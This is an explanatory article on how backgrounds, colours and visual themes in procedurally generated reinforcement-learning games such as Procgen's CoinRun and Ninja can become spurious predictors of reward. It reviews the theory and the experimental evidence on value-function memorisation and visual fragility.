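# Backgrounds, colours and visual themes as misleading reward cues in procedurally generated reinforcement-learning tasks

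## What are visual nuisance features in a generated task, and when do they predict reward?

Procedural generation means building game levels, mazes or other task instances with a program instead of by hand. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers use it to check whether an agent has picked up a general skill or has only learned the levels it practised on. A procedural generator takes a random seed, usually an integer, and uses it to determine both the layout of a level and its visual theme (the backdrop, colours, ground textures, and player and enemy sprites). The layout determines what the agent has to do, while the theme affects neither the rules nor the reward, and a human player soon stops noticing it. An agent that learns from raw images doesn't start out knowing that the theme is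 irrelevant. If levels with a desert backdrop happen to be short and easy in training, the agent can use the backdrop to predict reward as readily as anything else on the screen.

A nuisance feature is a part of the image that affects neither the task's dynamics nor its reward. Some are still statistically associated with reward in the agent's training levels, and these are called reward-predictive.

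### The learning problem

At each time step the agent receives an observation (here an image), chooses an action and receives a reward, and the task moves to a new state. The return from step t is the sum r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written π(a | o), gives the probability of each action a for an observation o, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Most agents also learn a value function V, which estimates the return from an observation. The advantage of an action is Q − V, where Q is the expected return after taking that action. It measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. In an image-based agent, a neural network called the encoder turns the image into a feature vector, and further layers use this vector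 to compute the policy and the value.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard training method in this field. It collects a batch of play with the current policy, then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much one update can change these probabilities, which keeps training stable.

### Procgen and CoinRun

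Much of the evidence on visual themes comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 simple arcade-style games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In every game, the agent sees a 64×64-pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions. The generator sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. To measure generalization, the experimenter trains an agent on a fixed, finite set of levels and then tests it on the full distribution, which is practically unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels for the hard version of the games and 200 for the easy version, which needs about an eighth of the computing power. The usual number is now 200. In almost every game, PPO agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many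 as 10,000 levels.

Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues report in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that the generator picks the backgrounds and artwork in all the games, though some games have a richer pool than others. The paper describes a 2020 competition that trained agents on 200 levels and scored them on 1,000 random ones.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, the oldest game in the suite, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The player starts at the far left and must run and jump past pits and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability, which influences the number, length and height of the level's sections and the frequency of obstacles. An optimal player needs between 50 and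 500 steps. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, a coin worth 1 has a value of about 0.95 at the start of a 50-step level and about 0.61 at the start of a 500-step level, so any clue to a level's length helps an agent predict value.

The look of a CoinRun level comes from a separate pool. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) count 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 player sprites and 9 moving obstacles. These make 9,180 combinations, so 200 training levels can show at most about two per cent of them. Each background appears in about six of those levels on average.

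### Separating the task from its picture

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact model of the situation. They start from a single game with fixed states, actions, rewards and rules. A level parameter θ (in effect the seed) leaves all of that alone and selects only the function that turns a state s into an observation:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

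The function f is the same in every level and draws what matters, such as the player, the monsters and the items. The function g_θ differs from level to level and draws everything else, such as the background and textures, which are the nuisance features. The function h combines their outputs into one image.

Let R_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π in level θ. The generalization gap is the average return over the n training levels minus the expected return over the whole distribution of levels:

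gap(π) = (1/n) · Σ R_{θ_i}(π) − E_θ[R_θ(π)]

In this model, a policy whose actions do not depend on g_θ earns the same reward in every level, so its gap is zero. Any gap is therefore due to observational overfitting, which Song and colleagues define as fitting properties of the observation that are irrelevant to the underlying dynamics.

The nuisance part, g_θ(s), is a function of the state, so it can carry information about the state. Song and colleagues work through a linear case in which f and g_θ each multiply the state by a matrix that preserves all the information in it. With only one training level, the agent can recover the state equally well from the shared part of the observation or from the level-specific part. A policy that puts weight α on the first and 1 − α on the second earns the same optimal training return for every value of α, but only α = 1 still works when the level changes.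 Reward alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the policy that generalizes.

In real generated games such as Procgen's, unlike in the model, the seed changes the layout as well as the look. CoinRun agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 500 levels, using the larger of their two standard networks, solved about 99% of the training levels and 80% of new ones. These figures don't show how much of the 19-point gap comes from unfamiliar backgrounds and how much from unfamiliar arrangements of pits. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of Procgen in general, that its train–test gaps mix shifts in appearance with shifts in scene composition.

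### Where a correlation with reward can come from

A nuisance feature can predict reward without causing it. This association can arise by chance in a small sample of levels, from scenery that moves as the agent moves, from a generator that assigns themes by depth, or from the agent's habits.

According to the documentation of the US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, an extension of Procgen, each standard level draws its background, sprites and other elements independently, and test levels come from the same distribution as training levels. Background and difficulty are therefore unrelated over all possible levels, but they can easily be correlated by chance in a training set of 200. If each of CoinRun's 34 backgrounds and each of its three difficulties is equally likely, then on average between four and five backgrounds will appear in a 200-level training set but never in a level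 of the highest difficulty. Within that set, each of these backgrounds is a perfectly accurate sign that the level is not a hard one. With 500 levels, the expected number of such backgrounds drops to about 0.25, although milder imbalances remain.

In a side-scrolling game, the scenery slides backwards as the character runs forwards, so a cloud's position on the screen tracks progress through the level. Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the reward is horizontal distance gained. Their saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted clouds and background textures as well as the timer in the corner. The evidence is much stronger for the timer. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the same training reward of 5,000, and blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the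 average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. For the clouds, the only evidence is the saliency maps, which indicate that the network responds to them but not why. Adding training levels would not remove this kind of correlation, because the scenery scrolls in all of them. It would only make it harder to gain reward by memorising which cloud appears near the end of which level.

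Some generators tie the visual theme to the task on purpose. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) is a three-dimensional game in which the agent climbs a tower of up to 100 floors, with floor plans that grow more complex with height. Juliani and colleagues show the early floors in a theme called Ancient, the middle ones in Moorish and the later ones in Industrial. An agent that sees Moorish walls can infer that it has already climbed some way and that harder rooms lie ahead. A larger sample of towers would confirm this association rather than dilute it, because the generator itself pairs themes with heights. The pairing is a reasonable design choice that gives players variety and a natural progression, but it also makes theme and expected reward correlated in every tower that follows the scheme.

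An agent's own behaviour can also create the correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their plainest example, an agent earns its reward by fetching a key near one end of a corridor and then opening a door at the other. In training it always starts near the key. Once it has learned the shortest route, it always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can act on its position alone and ignore whether it has the key. If the same agent is then placed beside the door without the key, it walks straight to the door.

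The formal definition compares what the agent sees with what it would see under an intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent's representation keeps. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the transitions. The left side is the reward in the states that π actually visits. On the right, "do" means setting the kept variables by hand and allowing every state compatible with them, visited or not. Near the door, the left side is always the reward for an agent with the key, while the right side includes agents without it.

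Position in a corridor matters for the task, so it is not a nuisance feature. But Suau and colleagues also prove that the smallest representation sufficient under a fixed policy can contain variables that are unnecessary for the task as a whole. A patch of scenery that the agent passes at the same moment in every run is a plausible example. They count the Sonic timer as one such variable, since it measures progress only because the agent plays each level in nearly the same way each time.

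Their experiments, all in small grid worlds, are consistent with the account. PPO agents' returns on altered versions of the tasks rose at first, then began to fall when the policy settled on one route. DQN, which learns from stored experiences of many earlier policies, kept its performance on both the original and altered versions unless Suau and colleagues shrank the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the actions with random ones protected PPO in one maze but was not enough in the key-and-door corridor.

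In a follow-up, *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) traces part of the problem to the quantity that weights each update. The advantage of a state and action can be rewritten as (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) times the difference between their Q-value and the average Q-value of the other state–action pairs that share the same representation. Familiar pairs therefore get smaller updates and rare ones get larger updates. In three simple environments, agents trained with raw Q-values failed when they left their usual paths, while agents trained with advantages coped. Using advantages can only protect partially, because PPO, which failed in the 2023 experiments, normally uses them already. Suau also finds that batch size and advantage normalization can change the representation considerably. How much policy confounding matters in games with rich images is still uncertain; Suau and colleagues expressly left realistic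 settings out of their study.

### Reliance and visual fragility

All of these cases differ from one in which the background stays the same throughout training and changes only at test. A feature that never varies cannot correlate with return, so the agent has no opportunity to learn such an association. Performance may still collapse. Lee and colleagues trained PPO agents on a single CoinRun level until they succeeded every time, then changed only the background's style, and the success rate fell to 34.6%. Probably the encoder produces unfamiliar features from an unfamiliar image, and the later layers respond badly to them. Even here, the background could have indicated progress during training, because the agent stays at the centre of the image and any scenery fixed to the level shifts position as it runs. Similar tests in continuous-control tasks replace a plain backdrop with video. Song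 and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks with changing backgrounds did not require the background to be correlated with progress, whereas theirs does.

*Reliance* means that the agent's actions or value estimates change when only the nuisance feature changes, because training associated that feature with return. *Visual fragility* means that performance falls under an unfamiliar appearance, whether or not that appearance ever predicted reward. An agent can have both faults, but they need different remedies. Training on a wider range of backgrounds may cure fragility but leave reliance in place if each new background is still paired with a particular kind of level.

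A drop in return after a visual change does not show whether the agent had learned a misleading reward cue or was simply seeing unfamiliar images. This is true even in KAGE-Bench, a platform game in which rules and rewards stay fixed while the experimenter varies one visual element at a time. Cherepanov and colleagues average a policy's action probabilities over the images that a given rendering produces for each state, which yields an "induced" policy defined directly on states. They prove that the loss of return under a new rendering equals the difference in return between two such induced policies in the same underlying game, so the visual change accounts for the entire loss. In their PPO experiments, new backgrounds and new lighting or colour filters often made agents fail, while changes to the player's sprite did comparatively little harm. But the theorem holds equally for an agent that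 had learned "blue sky means a short level" and for one that had never seen a blue sky.

A crossed design would separate reliance on a theme as a reward cue from general fragility to changes in appearance. One agent trains on levels where theme and outcome go together, such as forest levels that are always short and desert levels that are always long. It is then tested on long forest levels and short desert levels. Both themes are familiar, so novel appearance cannot explain a drop in performance. A second agent, trained on the same themes and lengths in every combination, serves as a control. If it handles the test levels and the first agent does not, the pairing in training caused the failure. Testing both agents on a theme neither has seen measures fragility separately. The value function can also be tested by redrawing one frame of a long level in the forest theme, with nothing moved.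 An agent that relies on the theme should then predict *more* reward than before, whereas fragility alone gives no reason to expect an error in that direction.

In image classification, Lee and colleagues trained a standard network on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 40.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes, which suggests the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in reinforcement learning, using models that take in images and text and learn to rate picture quality. The researchers added pieces of text to the training examples. The models learned to exploit the text when it was correlated with human quality scores, even if its wording had nothing to do with quality, but were unaffected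 by the same text when it was uncorrelated with the scores. The cue is verbal and the task is very different from a platform game, but the comparison isolates the effect of the correlation.

The standard version of Procgen cannot vary theme and layout independently, because a single seed sets both. The US Army Research Lab's extension lets an experimenter withhold a chosen fraction of backgrounds from training in the games that support it, which directly tests how fragile an agent is when it meets unfamiliar backgrounds. Pairing themes with level lengths in training and then swapping the pairings would require modifying the generator.

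## How can a background chosen at random come to predict reward?

A simple calculation gives the likely size of the chance correlation between background and level length. Suppose that a generator makes 200 levels and gives each one of 34 backgrounds, all equally likely, without regard to length. An agent that remembered the average length of the levels with each background could use that table to guess how long a level will be. Across the training levels, the table accounts on average for a share

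(k − 1) / (n − 1)

of the variance in length, where n is the number of levels and k is the number of different backgrounds among them. With 200 levels and 34 backgrounds the share is 33/199, or about 17%. With 10,000 levels it is 33/9,999, or about 0.3%.

The formula comes from sampling theory. If the n lengths have sample variance S², the mean of a random group of n_g levels varies around the overall mean with variance (S²/n_g)(1 − n_g/n). Multiplying this by n_g and adding up the k groups gives an expected between-group sum of squares of S²(k − 1), while the total sum of squares is S²(n − 1). This holds for any distribution of lengths, as long as background and length are independent. Giving the backgrounds equal probabilities matters only because it makes all 34 likely to appear.

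The 17% does not carry over to new levels. Each table entry averages only about six training levels, so the table's mean squared error there is about a fifth larger than the error from always guessing the average length.

The rest of the visual theme makes individual levels easier to recognise. Lee and colleagues count 9,180 theme combinations in CoinRun. If all are equally likely, the chance that a given level shares its combination with none of the other 199 is (1 − 1/9,180)^199, or about 98%. A table indexed by combination could therefore store the exact length of nearly every training level. Even among 10,000 levels, about a third would have a unique combination, and a table of about 6,100 entries would account for about 61% of the variance in length. Such a table requires far more memory and finer visual discrimination than one with 34 entries, so the calculation shows only what information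 is available, not what a network will learn.

The 98% figure also assumes that the agent can see every element, but an opening frame may contain no monster. Without the obstacle sprites, there are 1,020 combinations, and about 82% of 200 levels have a unique one. With only the background and ground, there are 204 combinations, and about 38% of levels have a unique one. These shares would probably be lower if some combinations were more likely than others, because the common ones would repeat more often.

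Length is only an example here, since the same formula applies to any property of the layout. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun, a level ends when the player dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. The return therefore depends on the level's length and on whether the agent survives, and a background can correlate with either by chance.

### Why value estimates call for level-specific information

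A correlation in the training set does harm only if training makes the agent learn it. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus argue that the value function creates pressure to do so. Their example uses two levels of Ninja, another side-scrolling Procgen game, in which the goal is always to the right and gives a reward of 10. The opening frames are equivalent in everything that matters for play, including the positions of the character, the bombs and the platform, but one level has a black background and the other a blue one. A standard PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50.

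The best first action is the same in both levels, which is to move right. The values differ, because the reward arrives later in the longer level. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Raileanu and Fergus used, they are

10 × 0.999^24 ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999^50 ≈ 9.51.

The agent sees only part of the level at a time, so nothing relevant in the opening frame shows how far away the goal is. The agent can predict the distance only in a training level that it recognises, and the background is one way to recognise it. If the goal is closer in a training level with a black background than in one with a blue background, a network that learns to output a higher value for black will fit the training data better. In most image-based agents, the policy and the value function share an encoder, so the policy can also use features learned for predicting value. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that the policy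 can overfit to these features.

The cost of not recognising the level has a simple expression in Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*. Let V_z(s) be the value of input s in level z, and let q_z(s) be the probability of being in level z given that input. A value network trained with squared error does best by predicting the average

V̄(s) = Σ_z q_z(s) · V_z(s)

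and the squared error that remains, averaged over levels, is the variance of V_z(s) across them. Any part of the image that narrows down z can reduce this error. For the two Ninja frames without their backgrounds, the best prediction is about 9.64, which is off by about 0.13 in each level. With the backgrounds, the error can drop to zero.

This incentive is small, because the two values differ by only 0.25, or 2.5% of the reward, and predicting the midpoint for both gives a squared error of just 0.016. The gap would be larger with a discount factor of 0.99, which would make the values 7.86 and 6.05. Failure matters much more. PPO agents in the same paper averaged 7.3 on their Ninja training levels, so they reached the goal in about 73% of runs. A reward that is 10 with probability 0.73 and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 20. Part of that variance is luck within a level, and part arises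 because some levels are harder for the agent than others. A background that happened to mark the levels the agent usually fails could therefore reduce the value error far more than one that marked the long levels. Raileanu and Fergus emphasise the number of remaining steps, but their argument applies equally well to difficulty, which, judging by these figures, is probably the larger factor.

Advantages depend much less on the level than values do. If the agent wastes one step at the start and then plays as before, the reward arrives one step later, so the advantage of waiting is −(1 − γ) times the value, or about −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. These advantages differ by only a thousandth as much as the values do. Raileanu and Fergus plotted the advantage of doing nothing in both levels and found that it was approximately equal, both in the true advantages and in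 the agent's estimates. This is why their two algorithms, DAAC and IDAAC, train the policy's encoder on advantages instead of values.

A policy can also benefit from recognising a level, because an agent that knows which level it is in can prepare for a pit that is still off the screen. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves more generally that a policy that generalizes to unseen levels may be suboptimal on the training levels, because knowledge of the specific level could improve it. Recognising the level therefore helps with both choosing actions and predicting value, but it helps more with value. This is because the best action in a frame often depends on what is nearby, while the value depends on everything still to come.

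### Evidence from trained agents

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents for 25 million steps and plotted their value estimates at each step of a run through one Ninja level. The true value rises in an almost straight line along a successful run, because each remaining step discounts the reward by a factor of 0.999. The estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels also followed a nearly straight line, but those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. Plots for single levels of CoinRun, Climber and Jumper showed the same contrast.

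The evidence for memorisation is that the first agent's value estimate rises in such a straight line and the second agent's does not. A rising estimate alone would be weak evidence, because any competent value function should give higher estimates as the agent gets past hazards, whether or not it has memorised the level. The evidence comes from only one level per game.

Another test uses only the first frame of each level, which in Climber, Jumper and Ninja shows little of the rest of the level. Raileanu and Fergus took 200 levels that every agent had trained on and measured how much each agent's predicted values varied across their first frames. An agent that cannot tell the levels apart should predict similar values for all of them. The variation generally shrank as the number of training levels increased, as expected if agents trained on fewer levels had memorised each level's value.

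The Ninja agent trained on 200 levels scored 5.9 on test levels, with a value loss (the mean squared error of its value predictions) of 0.2. The agent trained on 10,000 levels scored 8.8, with a loss of 0.3. Raileanu and Fergus normalise rewards during training, so these losses are not in the same units as the values of 9.76 and 9.51. DAAC, which uses separate policy and value networks, was trained on 200 levels and scored 7.3 with a loss of 0.2 in this comparison, although its average test score over ten runs was 6.8. Accurate value predictions are therefore compatible with better generalization when the policy has its own encoder.

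Raileanu and Fergus then trained agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. In most of the 16 Procgen games, both the test score and the value loss increased with the number of levels, so agents with less accurate value estimates generalized better. In a single environment, one would expect the opposite, because more accurate value estimates normally lead to better policy updates.

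The trend fits the theory, but it could also arise because the number of levels affects generalization and value loss separately. More levels improve generalization for many reasons. They also make values harder to fit, because each agent trains for the same total number of steps. An agent spends an average of 125,000 steps in each level when there are 200 levels, but only 2,500 when there are 10,000. Less training per level would likely raise the loss even if backgrounds played no part.

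Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, in fact draw the opposite conclusion about memorisation. They argue that with fewer frames per level, the value network has to memorise more. Their measure is stiffness, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the value loss at two different states:

ρ(s, s′) = ∇J(s) · ∇J(s′) / (‖∇J(s)‖ ‖∇J(s′)‖)

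When stiffness between two states is high, an update that improves the prediction for one tends to improve it for the other, whereas low stiffness means the network has to fit states more or less one by one. Moon and colleagues averaged stiffness over all pairs in batches of 16,384 states, using agents trained with phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO with separate policy and value networks. Stiffness fell as the number of training levels grew towards 200. This could reflect memorisation, as they suggest, or a more varied set of states that call for different updates.

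In one experiment, they lowered the value network's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, which on average improved both training and test returns across the Procgen games. For the two Ninja levels, this change would widen the difference in value from 0.25 to about 1.1, so if differences in length were the main cause of overfitting, one would expect the change to make overfitting worse. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a lower discount factor also shrinks value estimates in general, which was the reason for trying it. Moon and colleagues also obtained strong generalization with a single shared encoder, by updating the value function less often and on more data at a time, so sharing an encoder evidently doesn't by itself prevent a policy from generalizing.

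Liu and colleagues challenge the link between accurate values and poor generalization most directly, because they kept the number of levels fixed. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, half easy and half hard, with one encoder for policy and value. In one version, the value function had a separate output for each level and received the level's index during training, but the policy never did. This version's average return on 600 unseen levels per game, relative to the ordinary agent's, rose by 40.8%, and its value loss was lower in 11 of the 16 games. More accurate values can therefore go with better performance on new levels when the policy and value function share an encoder.

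This result is less damaging to Raileanu and Fergus's theory than it looks, because the theory would also predict an improvement: if the value function is given the level's index, the encoder no longer needs to identify the level from the background. But the theory would mainly predict a smaller gap between training and test scores, and the published scores don't consistently show one. In Ninja the gap was 2.32 points for the ordinary agent and 2.34 for the agent with the index, and in CoinRun it was 1.07 and 1.06. Across all 16 games, the gap widened in ten and narrowed in six. Training returns also rose, by 24.2% on average, which suggests that much of the benefit came from better learning in general.

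Liu and colleagues offer a mechanism that doesn't involve visual cues. If the value function predicts the average value over levels, V̄(s), instead of the value in level z, V_z(s), every advantage in that level is off by V_z(s) − V̄(s). In easy levels the agent gets more reward than predicted even when it plays badly, so PPO reinforces some mistakes. In hard levels good actions can look worse than average, so PPO makes them less likely. Giving the value function the level index removes this error. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much information about backgrounds the encoder held with and without the index.

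### Is it the background that identifies the level?

None of the experiments so far varies only the background. They suggest that agents recognise their training levels, at least when there are few of them. But the seed also sets the layout, so a network could identify a level by the heights of the first two ledges as easily as by its sky. Raileanu and Fergus's pair of Ninja frames rules out layout as a cue at the start of those two levels, but once the character moves, the layouts differ too.

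Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured level recognition directly by estimating the mutual information I(Z; L) between the encoder's features Z and the identity L of the training level. This is how much seeing the features reduces uncertainty about the level. When they gave PPO's policy and value function separate encoders on Procgen, the policy's features carried 20% less information about the level than a shared encoder's features did, and the value function's features carried 35% more. This supports the claim that predicting values requires more level-specific information than choosing actions does. The measurements don't show whether that information comes from backgrounds or layouts.

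They also prove that the generalization gap is at most

√(2D² · I(Z; L) / |L|)

where Z now stands for the policy's features, |L| is the number of training levels and no value exceeds D/2 in size. In Ninja values go up to 10, so D = 20. If the features identify each of 200 levels perfectly, I(Z; L) is ln 200, or about 5.3, and the bound is about 4.6 points. The gap of the PPO agents that Raileanu and Fergus trained was 1.4 points. The theorem guarantees that a policy whose features hold no information about the level has no gap, but it doesn't imply that a policy with such information must have a large one.

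*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) includes a proof that a policy's information about the training levels cannot exceed the information in the features it receives from the encoder. An encoder that recognises backgrounds therefore lets the policy act on them, but the layers above the encoder can still ignore them.

Not all information about value harms the policy. PPG periodically trains the policy's encoder to predict values, and this improves test scores, although Raileanu and Fergus's reasoning implies that it should hurt generalization. Garcin and colleagues found that this extra training increased the level information in the policy's features, but improved performance only when it used large, varied batches. They infer that such batches favour aspects of value that hold across levels, such as being close to a hazard,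 over facts about one level.

Raileanu and Fergus isolated the effect of the background in one experiment. They collected 1,000 frames from 20 training levels and redrew each frame with ten other backgrounds, changing nothing else. They measured how much the features, predictions and action probabilities changed. In Ninja, Jumper and Climber, the features of PPO and PPG agents trained on 200 levels changed more than those of DAAC and IDAAC. Their predictions generally changed more too, so the background affects the value estimate.

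The comparison of predictions is uneven, however, because it measures changes in predicted values for PPO and PPG but changes in predicted advantages for the other two methods, and advantages vary less to begin with. The action probabilities showed no significant difference between methods. Raileanu and Fergus call that result inconclusive because some of Procgen's actions have the same effect, so two policies can assign different probabilities to actions and still play identically. They also report how much the predictions changed but not in which direction, so the experiment shows that the value function responds to the background but not whether it relies on the background as a misleading reward cue or is simply fragile to visual changes.

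### Why gradient descent keeps weight on the nuisance part

In the Ninja example, the background is useful because nothing else in the frame shows how long the level is. In the linear model of Song and colleagues, the shared part of the observation is enough on its own, but training still puts weight on the nuisance part.

The model is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control theory problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. In the one-step version, the state s is a random vector with n components, the agent chooses an action a, and the cost is ½‖s + a‖². The best action is a = −s, which brings the state to zero. Instead of s itself, the agent observes W_c·s stacked on top of W_θ·s, a nuisance part with p components. The matrix W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ changes from level to level. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies this observation.

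Let W be the two matrices stacked. The expected cost on one level is ½‖I + KW‖², which is zero whenever KW = −I. This gives n² equations in the n(n + p) entries of K. With n = 10 and p = 1,000, there are 100 equations for 10,100 unknowns, which is why a single level has so many optimal policies.

The policy that generalizes puts no weight on the nuisance part of the observation, and gradient descent on one level cannot find it. The gradient of the cost is (I + KW)Wᵀ, so every update changes K only along the n directions in which the training level's observations vary. K keeps its initial values in the other p directions.

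Starting from zero, gradient descent arrives at the optimal policy with the smallest weights. With one training level, that policy splits the work equally and takes half of the action from the shared part and half from the nuisance part. On a new level the nuisance half turns into noise, and the agent cancels only about half of the state. Song and colleagues extend the calculation to m training levels whose nuisance matrices are mutually orthogonal. The shared part then supplies m/(m + 1) of the action on a training level and the nuisance part 1/(m + 1). For a start from zero, their formula for the average cost on new levels simplifies to

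n / (2(m + 1)²) · (1 + nm/p).

With n = 10 and p = 1,000, this is 1.26 after training on one level and 0.045 after training on ten. An agent that did nothing would have a cost of 5.

Networks normally start from random weights, and these add a second term. If the initial entries of K have standard deviation ψ, the extra cost is

(ψ²n²/2) · ((m + 2)/(m + 1) − m²n/((m + 1)p)).

With ψ = 1 and ten levels it comes to 50, about a thousand times the other term, though it shrinks with the square of ψ. The two terms correspond to different faults. The weight of 1/(m + 1) is reliance, because training produced it when the nuisance part predicted the right action. The leftover random weights, which were never associated with reward, cause visual fragility. They had no effect in training because the observations never varied in those directions, but they disturb the action when a new level's observations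 do.

In this one-step problem, the cost on new levels plateaus as the nuisance part gets larger. But the full problem runs over many steps and has a non-convex cost, and when Song and colleagues trained policies on it with different numbers of nuisance dimensions, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the dimensions about doubled the gap. Their conference poster shows the points close to a line of slope one half on logarithmic axes, from about 90 to 1,800 dimensions. This square-root relationship is a fit to the measurements and does not follow from their theorem. They suggest that the non-convex cost leads gradient descent to worse solutions as dimensions are added.

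The nuisance part in this model re-encodes the state, so it resembles scenery that scrolls with the player more than a fixed backdrop. The square-root rule also gives no figure for Procgen, because the number of independent directions that background pixels add to the encoder's input is unknown. Although a Procgen frame consists of 12,288 numbers, neighbouring background pixels are closely related.

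## Do agents trained on generated games use backgrounds and colours?

Most agents trained on generated games play much worse when an experimenter changes only the background, so the background affects what they do. It is harder to show that they learned to treat the background as a sign of reward. In most of the experiments, the training background either never varied or had no designed connection with the outcome, so a drop in score could just mean that the agents handle unfamiliar images badly. The clearest evidence that agents rely on a visual cue involves the colour of a goal object in a maze.

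### Saliency and attribution maps

Saliency maps are the weakest evidence. Song and colleagues made their Sonic maps by blurring one small patch of the frame at a time and measuring how much the network's output changed. So a highlighted cloud is one that changes the output when blurred. The map doesn't show whether the agent expects more or less reward when the cloud is there, or whether it would score worse without the cloud. The agent also never saw blurred patches in training, so the network may be responding to the blur itself. Blacking out the scoreboard during training gave better evidence, and it raised test reward by two to three times the standard deviation between runs. The equivalent experiment for the clouds would be to paint them out during training.

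Attribution is a related technique that uses a hidden layer of the network instead of the image. It estimates how much each unit in that layer raises or lowers an output, such as the value estimate. Roughly, it multiplies the unit's activity by the output's sensitivity to that unit.

Interpretability researchers used attribution to study a CoinRun agent that had trained for about two billion steps on an endless supply of levels and failed only about one level in 200. Its value estimate depended mainly on coins, obstacles and enemies. But on one frame, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. This was a recognition error, which is different from learning that a particular background goes with reward.

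The same researchers got quite different results from an agent trained on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised the number of steps to the end, and the features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. This is the most direct sign in CoinRun that value estimates can draw on scenery when training levels are few, and it fits Raileanu and Fergus's account of memorisation. Agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones.

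To measure the trend, two of the researchers rated how interpretable eight features were in agents trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they rated 20% as interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after 100,000. But one rated a 100-level agent at 52.5% and the other rated the same agent at 8.75%, and they could partly guess the number of levels from the value graphs. They also marked a feature down for attention to background objects, so the ratings are not an independent measure of how much the agents used backgrounds.

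Attribution is more convincing when an intervention confirms it. The researchers edited the weights of the original agent to remove the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, buzzsaw deaths rose to 32.2%, so the network had other ways of detecting them that did not show up in the attribution. They made a similar edit for enemies. Removing the background features from the 100-level agent would have tested whether its value estimates depended on them.

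Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, cite Atrey and colleagues, who concluded that saliency maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour and that researchers should run counterfactual experiments, changing the scene to see how the agent responds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Pong, where agents can appear to track the ball but may be using the opponent's behaviour as a proxy. Because the ball and the opponent move together, a saliency map that highlights the ball is weak evidence that the agent relies on it.

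A map from a familiar scene can also look sensible even though the agent will fail when the scene changes. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which averages the activity in the last convolutional layer after weighting each channel by its gradient. On the familiar background of their single CoinRun level, the PPO agent's maps picked out obstacles and coins. On new backgrounds, the activity sometimes spread widely across the image. The average entropy of the maps, a measure of this spread, rose from 2.77 to 3.54. If the entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, these values correspond to activity spread evenly over about 16 and 34 cells of the map.

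### Changing the background and keeping the level

The agents in that one-level experiment trained for 100 million steps. Their 34.6% success rate on new backgrounds is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Dropout, weight penalties and batch normalisation, which are standard ways to reduce overfitting, left that success rate between 25% and 34%.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the network produced similar features for the same situation against different backgrounds. They recorded human players on the familiar and unfamiliar versions of the level and fed the frames to the trained agent. For each frame of the familiar run, they found the frame of an unfamiliar run with the most similar features, then found that frame's closest match in the familiar run. If the background did not affect the features, this round trip should end within one frame of where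 it began. It did so only 18.9% of the time for the PPO agent, but 67.8% of the time when the agent was trained on randomly filtered images.

The low figure suggests that the failure begins in the encoder, which could happen without the agent learning to link background with reward. But the experiment can't rule out such a link, because the scrolling scenery could have marked progress.

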